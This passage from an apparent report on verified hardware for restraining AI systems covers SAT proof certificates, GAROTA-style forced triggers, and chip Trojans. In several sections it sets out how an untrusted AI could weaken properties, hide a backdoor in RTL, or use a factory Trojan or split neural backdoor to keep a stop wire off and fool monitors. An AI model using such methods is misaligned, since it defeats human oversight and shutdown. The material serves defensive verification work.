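learned:  ¬x3 ∨ ¬x7 ∨ x8
```

To check the learned clause, the checker assumes it is false, so `x3` and `x7` are 1 and `x8` is 0. Clause A then requires `x9` to be 1, and clause B requires it to be 0. This contradiction means the learned clause follows from A and B. The checker continues through the list until it reaches the empty clause, which no values can satisfy. The original formula therefore has no solution.

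DRAT, a widely used certificate format, lists the clauses the solver learned and those it deleted, so the checker has less to search. It allows some added clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't leave a solvable formula with no solution. LRAT also names the clauses needed at each step, in this example A and B. Because an LRAT checker doesn't have to search for them, it can be a very simple program, and researchers have formally verified such checkers.

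A certificate of this kind covers one formula. If the formula describes an 80-step search, the certificate confirms only that the search found no violation. For a property that must hold forever, the certificate can be an inductive invariant, such as `a + u ≤ 200` for P3. The checker then has to confirm that three formulas have no solution:

```
1. a = 0 and u = 0,  but  a + u > 200
2. a + u ≤ 200 before a step,  but  a + u > 200 after it
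3. a + u ≤ 200,  but  u > 200
```

The first would mean that the invariant fails at reset, the second that a step can break it, and the third that it doesn't guarantee P3. A solver can produce an LRAT certificate for each. The 2025 hardware model checking competition showed that such certificates are practical well beyond small examples.

These certificates don't show that the formulas describe the right circuit. A program translates the RTL into clauses, and if it makes a mistake, a valid proof can be about a different circuit. Dessouky and colleagues report that tools sometimes misinterpret parameters declared more than once and miss bugs as a result. Engineers can reduce this risk by translating the RTL with two independently written tools and checking that the results behave the same way, though both tools could make the same mistake.

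A certificate also cannot show that the properties and assumptions are right. Yan treats mistaken and vague specifications as kinds of hardware bug. Each of the misleading passes described above for the licence counter could come with a valid certificate.

### What an untrusted AI can supply

An untrusted AI system can supply the whole proof, including the certificates, because a small program can check all of it. If the AI system suggested `u ≤ 200` alone as the invariant for P3, the second check would fail. If it suggested an invariant that excluded states the circuit can reach, the first or second check would fail.

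This protection doesn't cover the properties. An AI system trying to escape control could change `|->` to `|=>` in P2, which would allow operations in the same cycle as a stop. It could assume that `req1` equals `req2`, or add `disable iff (reset)` so that the tool ignores an attack through the reset wire. After any of these changes, the solver could still produce a certificate that passes every check.

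People should finalize the RTL, properties and assumptions before an untrusted AI starts work, and the checker should read them from a copy that the AI can't alter. The AI should return only invariants and certificates. The checker has to run on a computer the AI doesn't control, because otherwise the AI could change the result on the screen.

An AI system can also suggest extra assertions fairly safely. If the tool proves each one before using it, an extra assertion can only add a requirement to the circuit. The main risk is that a long list of trivial assertions makes the specification look more thorough than it is. New assumptions and changes to existing assertions need careful human review, because a new assumption removes runs from consideration and a change to an assertion can weaken it.

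### How well language models write assertions

The easiest test researchers use for AI-written assertions is whether a tool accepts the syntax, and the next is whether the assertion holds on a correct circuit. A useless assertion can pass both. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AssertLLM2* that even a proven assertion can be trivial, vacuous or too weak to catch a bug.

They also criticise earlier tests for giving the model a correct version of the RTL. In real projects nobody knows yet whether the RTL is correct, and a model given the RTL can simply describe what the circuit does. Their benchmark contains 83 designs, averaging nearly 2,900 lines. In one task, the model gets only the written specification. In the other, it also gets RTL with five planted bugs and has to write assertions that expose them. The benchmark then tests the assertions against each bug separately.

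Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to write assertions for seven designs and created 20 mutants of each design per round. If the assertions caught fewer than 85% of the valid mutants, the researchers gave the model the ones it had missed and had it try again. In the best rounds, the assertions caught between 90% and 100% of valid mutants for six designs, but only 36.8% for a memory controller. The researchers attribute the low figure to timing changes that caused no visible failure within the 500 cycles they searched.

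But the model had seen the RTL, so these scores measure how closely the assertions described the existing circuit. Given the RTL for the licence counter with the `debug` wire, the model could assert that, whenever `stop` is 0 and either `valid` or `debug` rises, `accept` rises too. That assertion would catch many mutants, but it would also make the back door part of the specification.

*Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests meaning more directly, using a solver to check whether the model's property and a reference property imply each other. In the licence counter, where no licence can take effect during a stop, P2 with `|->` implies the version with `|=>`, but the reverse is false, so the test would detect this one-character error. Fu and colleagues say that general-purpose models, when simply prompted for properties, often produce ones with invalid syntax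 or the wrong meaning.

The test needs a reference property, which a new safety circuit doesn't have. But two people, or a person and a model, could each independently write the properties from the same written guarantee, then use the solver to compare the two versions. If they differ, the solver produces a run that one version allows and the other forbids, and the people responsible for the guarantee can decide which version they meant.

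## Join the circuit's proof to the processor and software around it

The licence counter's properties limit how many operations its two ports perform. They don't prevent an AI system from computing elsewhere on the chip or raising `valid` itself. In many designs, the program that checks the licence's signature shares a processor and memory with software the AI system may control. To claim that the whole chip operates within its licences, engineers have to prove properties of the circuit, the program and the processor separately, then combine the proofs. Each assumption in one proof must be proven in another or justified some other way.

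### VRASED, a joint proof of hardware and software

The best-documented examples come from microcontrollers, the small processors inside sensors and appliances. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, presented VRASED, which lets someone remotely check what software a device contains. They send the device a random challenge. A program on the device combines the challenge, the contents of memory and a secret key into a short number, which only someone with the key can compute. If malware has changed the memory, the number is wrong.

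Malware that controls the rest of the device's software might try to read the key, or to interrupt the program and move itself to a part of memory the program has already checked. VRASED adds a small circuit that watches the processor and resets the device if either happens. The researchers used a model checker to prove that the circuit follows its rules, and used a separately verified program for the calculation. They then proved that the circuit and the program together provide the security they had defined.

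The joint proof depends on seven assumptions. Five describe the processor, for example that a certain signal always carries the address of the memory being written. The other two concern the compiler and are needed because no verified compiler existed for this type of microcontroller.

Writing the assumptions down exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART. Its designers had assumed that they could instantly turn off interrupts, which make a processor put aside its current program and run another. But there is a short delay, and an interrupt during it could expose the key.

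VRASED can show that a device has been compromised, but it can't make the device do anything about it. Malware can discard the challenge. This may be enough for a chip that stops by default, since an authoriser can withhold the next licence from a chip that doesn't answer. If the stop is a program on the compromised device, something has to force that program to run.

### How GAROTA forces a program to run

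Two of VRASED's designers took up this problem with GAROTA, in which a chosen event, the trigger, raises an interrupt that starts a trusted program. Aliaj and colleagues built three versions. One sounds an alarm when a sensor gets too hot, and another runs a task at regular intervals. In the third, every arriving network message starts the trusted program, which resets the device if the message begins with the letter "r". This amounts to a remote off switch that malware on the device can't block. The example doesn't authenticate messages, so anyone who can send one to the device could reset it. The researchers note that a real system would need to check the sender.

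Malware has several ways to stop an ordinary interrupt from working. It can turn interrupts off, change the settings that decide which events cause one, or overwrite the program that should run. GAROTA's circuit watches for these moves and resets the microcontroller when it sees one:

| Event that causes a reset | What malware could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Outside code, or any device with direct memory access, writes to program memory | Replace the trusted program or redirect the interrupt |
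| Outside code, or any such device, writes to the interrupt settings | Stop the trigger from causing an interrupt |
| Outside code turns interrupts off | Ignore the trigger |
| The processor enters the trusted program anywhere but its first instruction | Skip a check |
| The processor leaves it before its last instruction | Cut the task short |
| An interrupt or direct memory access occurs while it runs | Take over the processor or alter the data in use |

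"Outside code" here means everything except the trusted program. The circuit detects these events from only a few signals: the address of the current instruction, writes by the processor and by direct memory access, the addresses of those writes, and whether interrupts are on or occurring. Its only output is the reset, and it doesn't change the processor.

After a reset, the microcontroller runs its start-up code and then the trusted program, before any other software. The researchers call this re-triggering on failure. A reset also turns off interrupts and direct memory access, so malware can't use them to disrupt the next run of the trusted program and keep the device resetting forever.

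### How the parts of the proof fit

Checking the circuit together with a whole processor would mean dealing with a vast number of states. Aliaj and colleagues instead divided the circuit into small modules. A program called Verilog2SMV translated the RTL into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker, which tested each module against its own rule. The processor appears only as a set of LTL formulas, the machine model. One of them is, in simplified form:

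```
IF    only the trusted program changes the trigger's settings
AND   only the trusted program turns interrupts off
THEN  G( trigger → F(PC = TCBmin) )
```

As before, PC is the address of the current instruction and TCBmin is where the trusted program begins. The argument for guaranteed triggering then goes like this:

1. NuSMV has shown that any attempt by outside code to change the trigger's settings causes a reset.
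2. By assumption, a change has no effect if a reset follows immediately. So only the trusted program can change the settings.
3. NuSMV has also shown that outside code can't turn interrupts off without a reset, which gives the other condition.
4. By the formula above, every trigger starts the trusted program.

A tool for LTL called Spot checked that the conclusion follows from the formulas. A second proof of the same kind covers re-triggering.

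NuSMV checked seven LTL statements in 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer, using 13.5 megabytes of memory. On a configurable chip, the circuit added 33 registers to the microcontroller's 692, and 42 lookup tables (small units of logic) to its 1,813. VRASED adds slightly more hardware. The low overhead is encouraging for safety circuits, though the microcontroller is tiny, with a 16-bit processor and about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory.

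The formula in step 4 contains much of the final guarantee. The proof assumes that the processor starts the right program when an interrupt is undisturbed. This assumption is plausible for a simple microcontroller, but anyone who attaches GAROTA to a different processor has to establish it again.

The guarantee about re-triggering is also weaker than it sounds. With TCBmax as the trusted program's last instruction, it is:

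```
G( PC in TCB → ( undisturbed W ( PC = TCBmax ∨ F(PC = TCBmin) ) ) )
```

"Undisturbed" means that the processor stays in the trusted program without interrupts or direct memory access. But the part of the formula with F again sets no deadline, so a device that let malware interrupt the program could restart it much later and still satisfy the formula. GAROTA's circuit is stricter because it resets immediately. Someone judging the design should therefore read the rules for each module as well as the overall guarantee.

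### What GAROTA takes for granted

The proofs hold for malware that controls all the software outside the trusted program and every device with direct memory access. They assume the following:

- **Processor:** It works as its specification describes, and the signals GAROTA watches always reflect what it is doing. A reset can't be blocked, and the start-up code eventually finishes.
- **Memory controller:** Every direct memory access shows up on the watched signals with the correct address. A reset turns such access off.
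- **Initial settings:** Whoever installed the device loaded the right program and connected the trigger to it.
- **Trusted program:** It is correct. GAROTA makes sure that it runs, whatever it does.
- **Surroundings:** Nobody tampers with the device physically, or blocks the network messages meant to trigger it.

The last item brings back the problem of the missing signal, because an AI system that controls a stop command's route can block the trigger. GAROTA's timer avoids this because the trusted program can wake up regularly and shut the device down unless it finds a recent permission. Aliaj's group describe earlier designs, called authenticated watchdog timers, that similarly force a reset unless a trusted controller authorises the device to continue.

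A message can also get lost inside the device. If malware starts a direct memory transfer just before a stop command arrives, the transfer can overlap with the trusted program's execution and cause a reset. GAROTA guarantees that the program then starts again, but not that it still has the command, because the reset may have cleared the register that held it.

### Attach the licence counter

Suppose a microcontroller with GAROTA checks licences for the licence counter. An arriving licence triggers the trusted program, which checks the signature and then writes to an address reserved for approvals. One line of RTL turns that write into `valid`:

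```
assign valid = approve_write & in_trusted;
```

`approve_write` is 1 while the processor is writing to the reserved address, and `in_trusted` is 1 while the current instruction belongs to the trusted program. Malware therefore achieves nothing by writing to the address. If `approve_write` were a stored bit, malware could set it in advance and wait for the trusted program to run.

The claim to establish is that the AI chip never performs more than 200 operations for each licence the authoriser has signed. It needs at least these parts:

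| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only the trusted program can raise `valid` | A proof about the line above |
| Nothing alters or interrupts the trusted program | GAROTA's proof and its assumptions |
| The program approves each signed licence at most once | A proof about the program, plus the belief that nobody can forge signatures |
| The ports perform at most 200 operations per approval | A SAT proof about the counter |

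P3 looks like the right property for the last row, but it isn't quite. The variable `u`, which counts operations, returns to 0 at every reset as well as at every licence. P3 alone would allow another 200 operations after each reset, without a new licence. The joint claim needs a variable that a reset doesn't clear:

```
initial v = 200;
always @(posedge clk)
  if (accept)  v <= 0;
  else         v <= v + op1 + op2;
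```

The property is that `v` never exceeds 200. `v` starts at 200, so even one operation before the first licence violates the property. The corrected counter passes because a reset sets the allowance to 0, and the inductive invariant is `a + v ≤ 200`.

The record of used licences is a more serious problem. GAROTA protects the microcontroller's data memory only while the trusted program runs. If the program keeps its record there, malware can erase the record between runs, resubmit an old licence and get another 200 operations, without violating any of GAROTA's properties. The record has to go in program memory, which only the trusted program can change.

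The difference in clock speeds also matters. If the microcontroller runs at 16 million cycles a second and the counter at a billion, a one-cycle write by the microcontroller keeps `valid` at 1 for about 62 of the counter's cycles. The corrected counter is still safe, because neither port operates while it is accepting a licence. One of the mutants in the previous section let port 1 operate then. That mutant stayed within the limit of 200 on its own, but with this microcontroller attached it could perform about 60 extra operations per licence. Neither `u` nor `v` would count them, because `accept` keeps setting both to 0. So the joint proof also needs the rule that no port operates while `accept` is 1.

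The original circuit with one stored bit does worst. Its proof assumes that `reset` stays at 0 after start-up, but GAROTA responds to every attack with a reset. If both use the same reset wire, malware can open the network even though both circuits behave exactly as proved. The malware makes a forbidden write, and GAROTA resets the device, which returns `stopped` to 0.

### Attacks on proved designs

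Researchers have successfully attacked systems in ways that the systems' proofs were supposed to rule out. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined VRASED and Sancus_V, a microcontroller design that isolates sensitive programs from other software. They found numerous attacks on the implementations, each of which violated a property that the designers had proved. They demonstrated the attacks in simulations that follow the hardware cycle by cycle.

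Some attacks exploited ordinary programming errors. Another used direct memory access in a new way to leak information through a side channel, an unintended output such as timing. Bognar and colleagues trace the failures to three causes: the implementation didn't match the model, the model left out something the attacker could do, or the reasoning contained a mistake. A solver's certificate can catch only some of the mistakes in reasoning.

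The researchers also note that several later designs rely on VRASED's security argument, and they showed that an attack on one extension of VRASED works on a design derived from it. They published no attack on GAROTA, but it uses the same open-source processor and a very similar machine model, so it deserves the same scrutiny. They offer patches that fix the particular flaws they found, and warn that others may remain.

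Proofs exclude large classes of attack, and a written list of assumptions gives a tester somewhere to start. But because of these limits, a team should still attack the finished implementation after every property has passed, ideally with people who didn't write the model.

### Prove the machine instructions on the actual processor

Like VRASED, most verified software relies on unproven assumptions about its compiler and processor. The original proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, covered its C code but assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware were correct. Rosemeyer (2025), in *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, tried to avoid such assumptions for one short routine by proving properties of its machine instructions as they run on the processor's RTL.

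CHERIoT-Ibex is a small processor whose memory references, called capabilities, contain limits on what a program may access. The hardware prevents programs from forging capabilities. Some capabilities are sealed, and software can't use them until a trusted routine unseals them. That routine must not leave the unsealed capability, or the secret authority it uses to unseal it, where other software could obtain it.

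Rosemeyer wrote properties of the form "if these instructions finish in this order, no register holds a secret at the end". The routine can end normally in seven ways, one successful and six after a failed check. Any of the 18 instructions on the successful path might also cause an error that interrupts the routine, which made 25 possible exits to verify.

Twenty-four of the 25 properties passed, and the other revealed a previously unknown bug. If the sealed object was shorter than 16 bytes, an instruction that read from it failed, and the routine stopped while a register still held a sensitive capability. SCI Semiconductor, the company developing the system, confirmed the bug. The property passed once Rosemeyer assumed that the object was long enough and readable, as the routine's intended use requires. Other software must therefore ensure that the object meets both conditions.

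The longest proof took about four hours, for a path lasting 20 clock cycles. For the shorter paths, proof time grew roughly in proportion to path length, starting at about seven minutes for six cycles. A program that checks public-key signatures runs for far more than 20 cycles, so this method can't yet verify one in a single proof. Knox, an earlier system, also proved circuits together with their software, but it couldn't handle public-key cryptography either.

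The proofs assume that interrupts are off, that instructions take the minimum time, and that memory responds within one cycle. SCI Semiconductor considered these conditions fair in practice. But if memory takes one cycle longer, the run no longer matches the sequence in the property, so the proof doesn't apply to it. An adversary might deliberately cause this delay on a chip where another device can keep the memory busy. Engineers would have to show that the delay can't happen, or write properties that allow for it.

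### Check the processor's results, or give programs separate processors

Unlike the designs so far, TrustGuard (2019) doesn't require trust in the main processor. It puts a simpler chip between the processor and everything outside the machine. The processor sends this chip the result of each instruction, and the chip repeats the calculation to check it. Output can leave only if it comes from the correct execution of approved software.

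The checking chip can keep up with a faster processor because it receives the results in advance, so it can check several instructions at once without waiting for each to finish. The designers measured an average slowdown of less than 15%. They argued that the chip is simple enough to verify formally, not that they had verified it.

TrustGuard could protect a monitor or a licence checker from a faulty or sabotaged processor. It would do less to contain an AI model, because the chip lets a harmful message through if the model's calculation is correct and the software running the model is approved. Checking all of a model's calculations would also take far more computing power than a small chip has.

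Yao and colleagues took another approach in 2023. In their smartphone design, programs that must be protected from each other use physically separate processors and memory. A security-critical program can get exclusive use of a processor and of devices such as the screen for a limited time. A few simple, formally verified hardware components control who has access to what. The proofs can stay small because so little is shared. For AI, the same approach would give the monitor and licence checker their own processor and memory, connected to the AI system's hardware by a few wires. The drawback is extra hardware that sits idle much of the time.

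### Many processors on one AI server

GAROTA monitors the current instruction of a single processor. An AI server contains main processors, several GPUs that each run thousands of threads at once, network cards, and small controllers that start and manage the other parts. Many of these run their own firmware, and several can access memory without going through a main processor.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Eclypsium showed that they could use direct memory access on an NVIDIA platform to change an AI model's weights while the model was in use, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it. It requires certain security settings to be off, and the attacker needs access to a data processing unit or to a baseboard management controller, a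 small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks the attack. An outside expert said the attack was fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access.

An AI system that gained the same access could edit the monitor or the licence checker without touching a correct safety circuit, if either is a program in ordinary memory. NVIDIA also runs Sentry on the data processing unit, so the protection is no stronger than the barriers around that card.

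GAROTA responds to a forbidden write by resetting everything, which suits a temperature sensor better than a server with many users. Larger machines usually rely on an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks each device's memory requests against a list of permitted addresses and refuses the rest. A proof has to show that all device requests go through the IOMMU, that it applies the list correctly, and that no untrusted program can edit the list. Proving this is easier than proving that every device makes only permitted requests.

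Some machines have no such unit, so their safety depends on the instructions given to the direct memory access (DMA) controller. Haglund and Guanciale (2022) addressed this case in *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA*. They studied more than 20 DMA controllers, built a general model, and used the theorem prover HOL4 to prove that the model keeps memory isolated.

Engineers who buy chips often don't have the RTL, so they have to build their models from the manuals. *Sockeye* (2025) describes a language for writing these models. A model covers the whole chip as documented and the ways software can configure it, and Sockeye searches it for settings that break a security rule. According to the paper, a system can be insecure because the hardware may contain a design flaw, the manual may be wrong or ambiguous, or the software may configure the hardware incorrectly. Sockeye can find bad configurations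 and design flaws that are visible in the manual, but it can't detect where the chip differs from the manual.

The assumption that trusted software is in place when the machine starts is also harder to justify when the machine has several processors. In secure boot, a processor starts a chain in which each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it, and every processor has to be genuine. *PA-Boot* (2022) presents a formally verified protocol for authenticating the processors during start-up. A proof about a protocol covers the messages the parts exchange, so the code that implements the protocol needs its own proof.

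NVIDIA has applied formal methods to some of its firmware. Since 2018 it has been rewriting some security-critical parts in SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove, for example, that a program never writes outside the memory reserved for an array. With more effort, the tools can also prove that a program computes the right result. The public accounts come largely through AdaCore, which sells the tools, and focus on why NVIDIA chose the language. An outsider relying on this firmware to enforce a licence would need to know which properties NVIDIA proved for which programs. They would also need to know what prevents other devices in the server from overwriting those programs, because a SPARK proof assumes that only the program changes its memory.

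## Carry the proof through to the manufactured chip

The proofs of P1, P2 and P3 concern the licence counter's RTL, which is a text file. Design tools, engineers and at least one factory turn that file into a chip, and at each stage a mistake or sabotage can change what the circuit does.

| Stage | What could change the circuit | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, from RTL to netlist | A fault or sabotage in the design tool | Equivalence checking |
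| Adding test circuits | A test mode that can overwrite stored bits | Equivalence checking with test mode off, plus proofs about test mode |
| Layout | A wrong connection or a late manual edit | Comparing the layout with the netlist |
| Masks | Someone edits the layout file on its way to the factory | Signed files, access records |
| Fabrication | Altered or added transistors, ordinary defects | Electrical tests, images of a sample |
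| Packaging | A swapped or additional chip | Tracking each part, X-rays |
| Loading keys | A wrong key, or a test mode left on | Reading the settings back |

### Compare the netlist with the RTL

Synthesis rewrites the logic heavily to make it smaller and faster. Equivalence checking proves that the behaviour stayed the same. The checker feeds the same inputs to the logic from before and after synthesis, and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. It then uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes any of these gates output 1.

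Port 2 of the corrected counter may operate only if `a` is at least 2, which is true when any bit except the lowest is 1. A synthesis tool might therefore build the comparison as an OR of seven bits:

```
left   = (a >= 2)                             (RTL)
right  = a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 | a7     (netlist)
differ = left ^ right
```

No value of `a` makes `differ` equal to 1, so the two agree. If the tool had connected `a0` as well, the solver would return `a` = 1, and the netlist would contain the flaw that the engineers removed from the RTL.

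To compare whole circuits, the checker pairs each flip-flop in the RTL with one in the netlist and lets the solver assign the stored values. It then compares the two circuits' outputs and the next value of every stored bit. If these agree for all 8,192 combinations of the eight stored bits and five inputs, the circuits will always behave alike when started in the same state and given the same inputs, so P1, P2 and P3 also hold for the netlist. The solver can also supply a certificate, so nobody has to trust the synthesis tool.

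Sometimes the check reports a difference that doesn't matter. The counter never goes above 200, so a tool might simplify the gates for higher values, and the solver would then report a mismatch at `a` = 255. Engineers can exclude such values, but they first have to prove that `a` never exceeds 200. Large multipliers are harder to check, because solvers often fail to finish comparing them. The licence counter has no multipliers, but checking a signature involves multiplying very large numbers.

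### Test circuits, layout and keys

Factories have to find chips with defective transistors, so engineers usually link the flip-flops into a scan chain. While a wire called `scan_en` is 1, each flip-flop takes the value of the one before it, and a tester can push in any state from outside. The tester can load 255 into `a` in eight cycles without a licence.

The usual equivalence check after this step passes because it assumes `scan_en` is 0, but anyone who controls that wire can set it to 1. Engineers could add a flip-flop outside the scan chain that keeps both ports silent from the start of test mode until the next reset, then prove that it works without constraining `scan_en`.

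The layout specifies the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A program works out which circuit those shapes form and compares it with the netlist. Up to this point the design is data, and engineers can check all of it on computers they trust. Then they send the layout to a factory, which makes the masks (stencils used to project the pattern onto silicon).

Factories test finished chips electrically, but mainly for defects. Many chips also test themselves and compress the results into a short signature. A wrong set of results can produce the right signature, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with malicious circuits that exploit this weakness.

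The authoriser's public key is added to the chip last, unless it is part of the layout. Petrie prefers to wire it into the circuit, because writing the key after manufacture gives someone a chance to write a different one. Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips its own key, so that a thief who steals one signing key can't unlock every chip. The two suggestions are hard to combine, because changing a wired-in key means changing a mask.

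### Changes that no RTL proof can see

Suppose someone at the factory adds a small circuit that watches `req1` for one particular 64-cycle pattern and, after seeing it, holds the counter's `stop` wire at 0. An AI system that knows the pattern can then prevent itself from being stopped for as long as it has licences. Random testing at a billion cycles a second would take almost 600 years, on average, to hit the pattern. The proof of P2 is still valid for the RTL, but the chip contains a different circuit.

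This hardware Trojan adds gates, but others leave the logic diagram unchanged. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) cites published examples of several kinds. Changing the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, can make a gate's output stick at one value while its shape and wiring look normal. An analog Trojan can use a tiny capacitor that gains charge each time a chosen wire switches, until the charge flips a stored bit. Other Trojans make a part wear out early, or make the chip's power consumption reveal a secret. An engineer who recovered the gates and wires from such a chip could find them all in the right place.

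### Photograph the chip and compare

The most direct check is to grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Puschner and colleagues did this in 2023 with four chips from different generations of manufacturing. In each one, six standard cells (ready-made gates from the manufacturer's library) differed from the layout that the inspectors received. Dorschel's group later ran a new method on the same images:

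| Smallest features | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method checks vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright spots in the images. For each type of cell, it aligns up to 50 copies and keeps the spots that most of them share, which removes random noise. It flags a cell if another type's pattern fits the cell's image clearly better than the expected type's pattern does. On the 65 nm chip, it often misidentified other bright marks as vias, which caused the many false alarms.

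The 2023 study found all 24 changes, but they were more or less random, and some of the swapped cells looked quite different from the originals. An informed attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells of equal width and different function, and found five pairs with identical via patterns in the 28 nm library and one pair each in the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Sharper images wouldn't help much, since the patterns are the same. More specialised imaging can reveal differences in doping, but it would be expensive across a whole chip.

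They then designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, without moving any wires. They didn't manufacture these chips. A simple test of the privilege rules would expose the backdoor because it has no secret trigger, and adding one would take more swaps.

An attacker could use the same kind of swap to change a wired-in public key. In the 40 nm library, the cell that supplies a constant 1 looks exactly like the one that supplies a constant 0. If engineers built a 256-bit key from these cells, swapping about half of them would produce a different key, and the images would not show the change. Sending the chip a licence signed with the original private key would reveal the swap, because the chip would reject the licence.

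Designers can prevent most of this by forbidding the design tools to use the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs. In the Ibex design, this increased area by 0.013% and power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker can still insert a forbidden cell, but the design no longer contains a lookalike for it to replace.

AI chips have much finer features than any chip in this study. Dorschel's group expect lookalikes to become more common as features shrink, though four libraries are a small sample. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nm in which 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

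### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split in two

A chip and the neural network it runs can each look harmless and still be dangerous together. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor for image classifiers between the two. They altered one to three neurons to produce unusually high values whenever an image contained a small coloured square. On its own, the model still classified such images correctly. A Trojan in the chip checked a few bits of those values and, when the values were high, increased the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

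An unaltered chip produced the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of the marked images. The altered chip produced it for all of them in the one-neuron version and for 93% to 100% in the three-neuron version. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

Two tools that scan models for backdoors flagged none of the altered models. They also missed the conventional backdoor used for comparison, so this result doesn't show much about the effect of splitting the backdoor. Better evidence comes from two tools that monitor a model's internal values as it processes an image. They caught 81% to 100% of marked images when the whole backdoor was in the model. With HAMLOCK, they flagged at most 27% of marked images, and flagged clean images about as often.

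The hardware half is less well tested. Amgain and colleagues estimated that the Trojan adds at most 0.1% to the chip's area and usually less than 0.05% to its power consumption, though one design used 3.4% more power. They argued that hardware tests would miss something so small and so rarely active, but they didn't run any. They studied specialised chips for small devices and excluded GPUs. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia says he expects the trigger to work for language models too. He recommends inspecting the finished chip and monitoring the model while it runs.

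A monitor that is a neural network could have such a backdoor. Whenever a dangerous action contained the trigger pattern, the monitor would classify it as harmless and `stop` would stay at 0, even though P1, P2 and P3 all held. If the attacker had put the hardware half of the backdoor, the Trojan, into the RTL, a SAT solver could catch it. The solver would search for neuron values at which the RTL's result differs from the specified arithmetic, and it would find values that set off the Trojan. Nobody would need to know what those values meant. If the attacker added the Trojan at the factory, this check would miss it, because the check is run on the design before manufacture.

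### When an AI system helps to design the chip

Chip companies increasingly use language models to write RTL, and some of that RTL may end up in hardware meant to restrain AI systems. The models make unintentional mistakes. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) describes a collection of 60,000 designs written by four models. About 60% of the designs contained catalogued security weaknesses. The best of the four models was GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figure doesn't show how often current models introduce such weaknesses.

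A model can also write bad hardware on purpose, or because someone has tampered with its training. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes RTL-Breaker, an attack that plants examples in public training data so that certain rare words in a request make the model produce hardware that is inferior or contains a Trojan. These words include "secure" and "robust", which someone ordering a safety circuit would use. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review, finds that research on defences lags behind research on attacks. If a flaw reaches the manufactured chip, making a corrected one often costs millions of dollars, and chips already in use may be impossible to fix, according to *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026).

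Another model may be able to find the Trojans. In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and Patooghy (2024) had three language models insert Trojans into a memory, an encryption circuit and a communication circuit. Every Trojan that a design tool could turn into gates escaped one machine-learning detector. In *TrojanWhisper* (2024), two language models found all the Trojans in designs of the same three kinds, but one model began to miss some after the researchers altered the code. All these models are two years old, and newer ones are much better at both writing and reading code. Neither experiment shows whether models have improved more at inserting Trojans or at finding them.

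Proofs avoid this contest because a SAT solver checks a circuit the same way no matter who wrote it. As long as people control the properties and assumptions, a proof of P1 to P3 is just as valid for RTL written by a hostile AI system. But P1 to P3 don't forbid a `debug` wire that refills the allowance, so the AI system could add one.

Equivalence checking closes that gap for a small circuit. People write a plain version of the licence counter in about ten lines. The AI system may then optimise it freely, and the solver compares the two versions. A `debug` wire would have no counterpart in the plain version, so the solver could set it to 1 and find a run in which the circuits differ. The same check would find any other backdoor that changed an output, even one nobody had thought of. RTL-Breaker includes a slow adder in place of a fast one among its examples of inferior hardware. The slow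 adder would pass because it gives the same sums, so engineers would need a separate timing check to catch it.

Several other checks lose their value when the designer is untrusted. The AI system may have written tests that avoid its own backdoor. A second copy of the same model may overlook the same flaw or help hide it. Even if the logic can't be changed, the AI system can choose where each cell goes, which may make the circuit easier to disturb physically. The rest of an AI chip is a bigger worry, since nobody can write a ten-line version of it, and the AI system could add a path there that bypasses the safety circuit.

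### What the remedies are worth

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG's design to be open so that rival countries can each look for backdoors. Anyone can then repeat the proofs and equivalence checks, but this doesn't show that a particular chip matches the design. They also point out that building the Guarantee Processor into the AI chip puts both on the same masks, so nobody can divert chips before the processor is added. A component added later needs extra protection on its way to the data centre. But the more closely engineers integrate the safety hardware into a proprietary chip, the less outsiders can audit, so Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to separate blocks whose design the manufacturer can publish.

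For sabotage in the factory, Petrie's remedy is to take apart and photograph a random sample of chips. How well this works depends on how many chips the attacker changed:

- If the change is in the masks, every chip has it, and one good set of images may be enough.
- If 10,000 chips out of a million are different, photographing about 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
- If a single chip is different, the same chance requires destroying 950,000.

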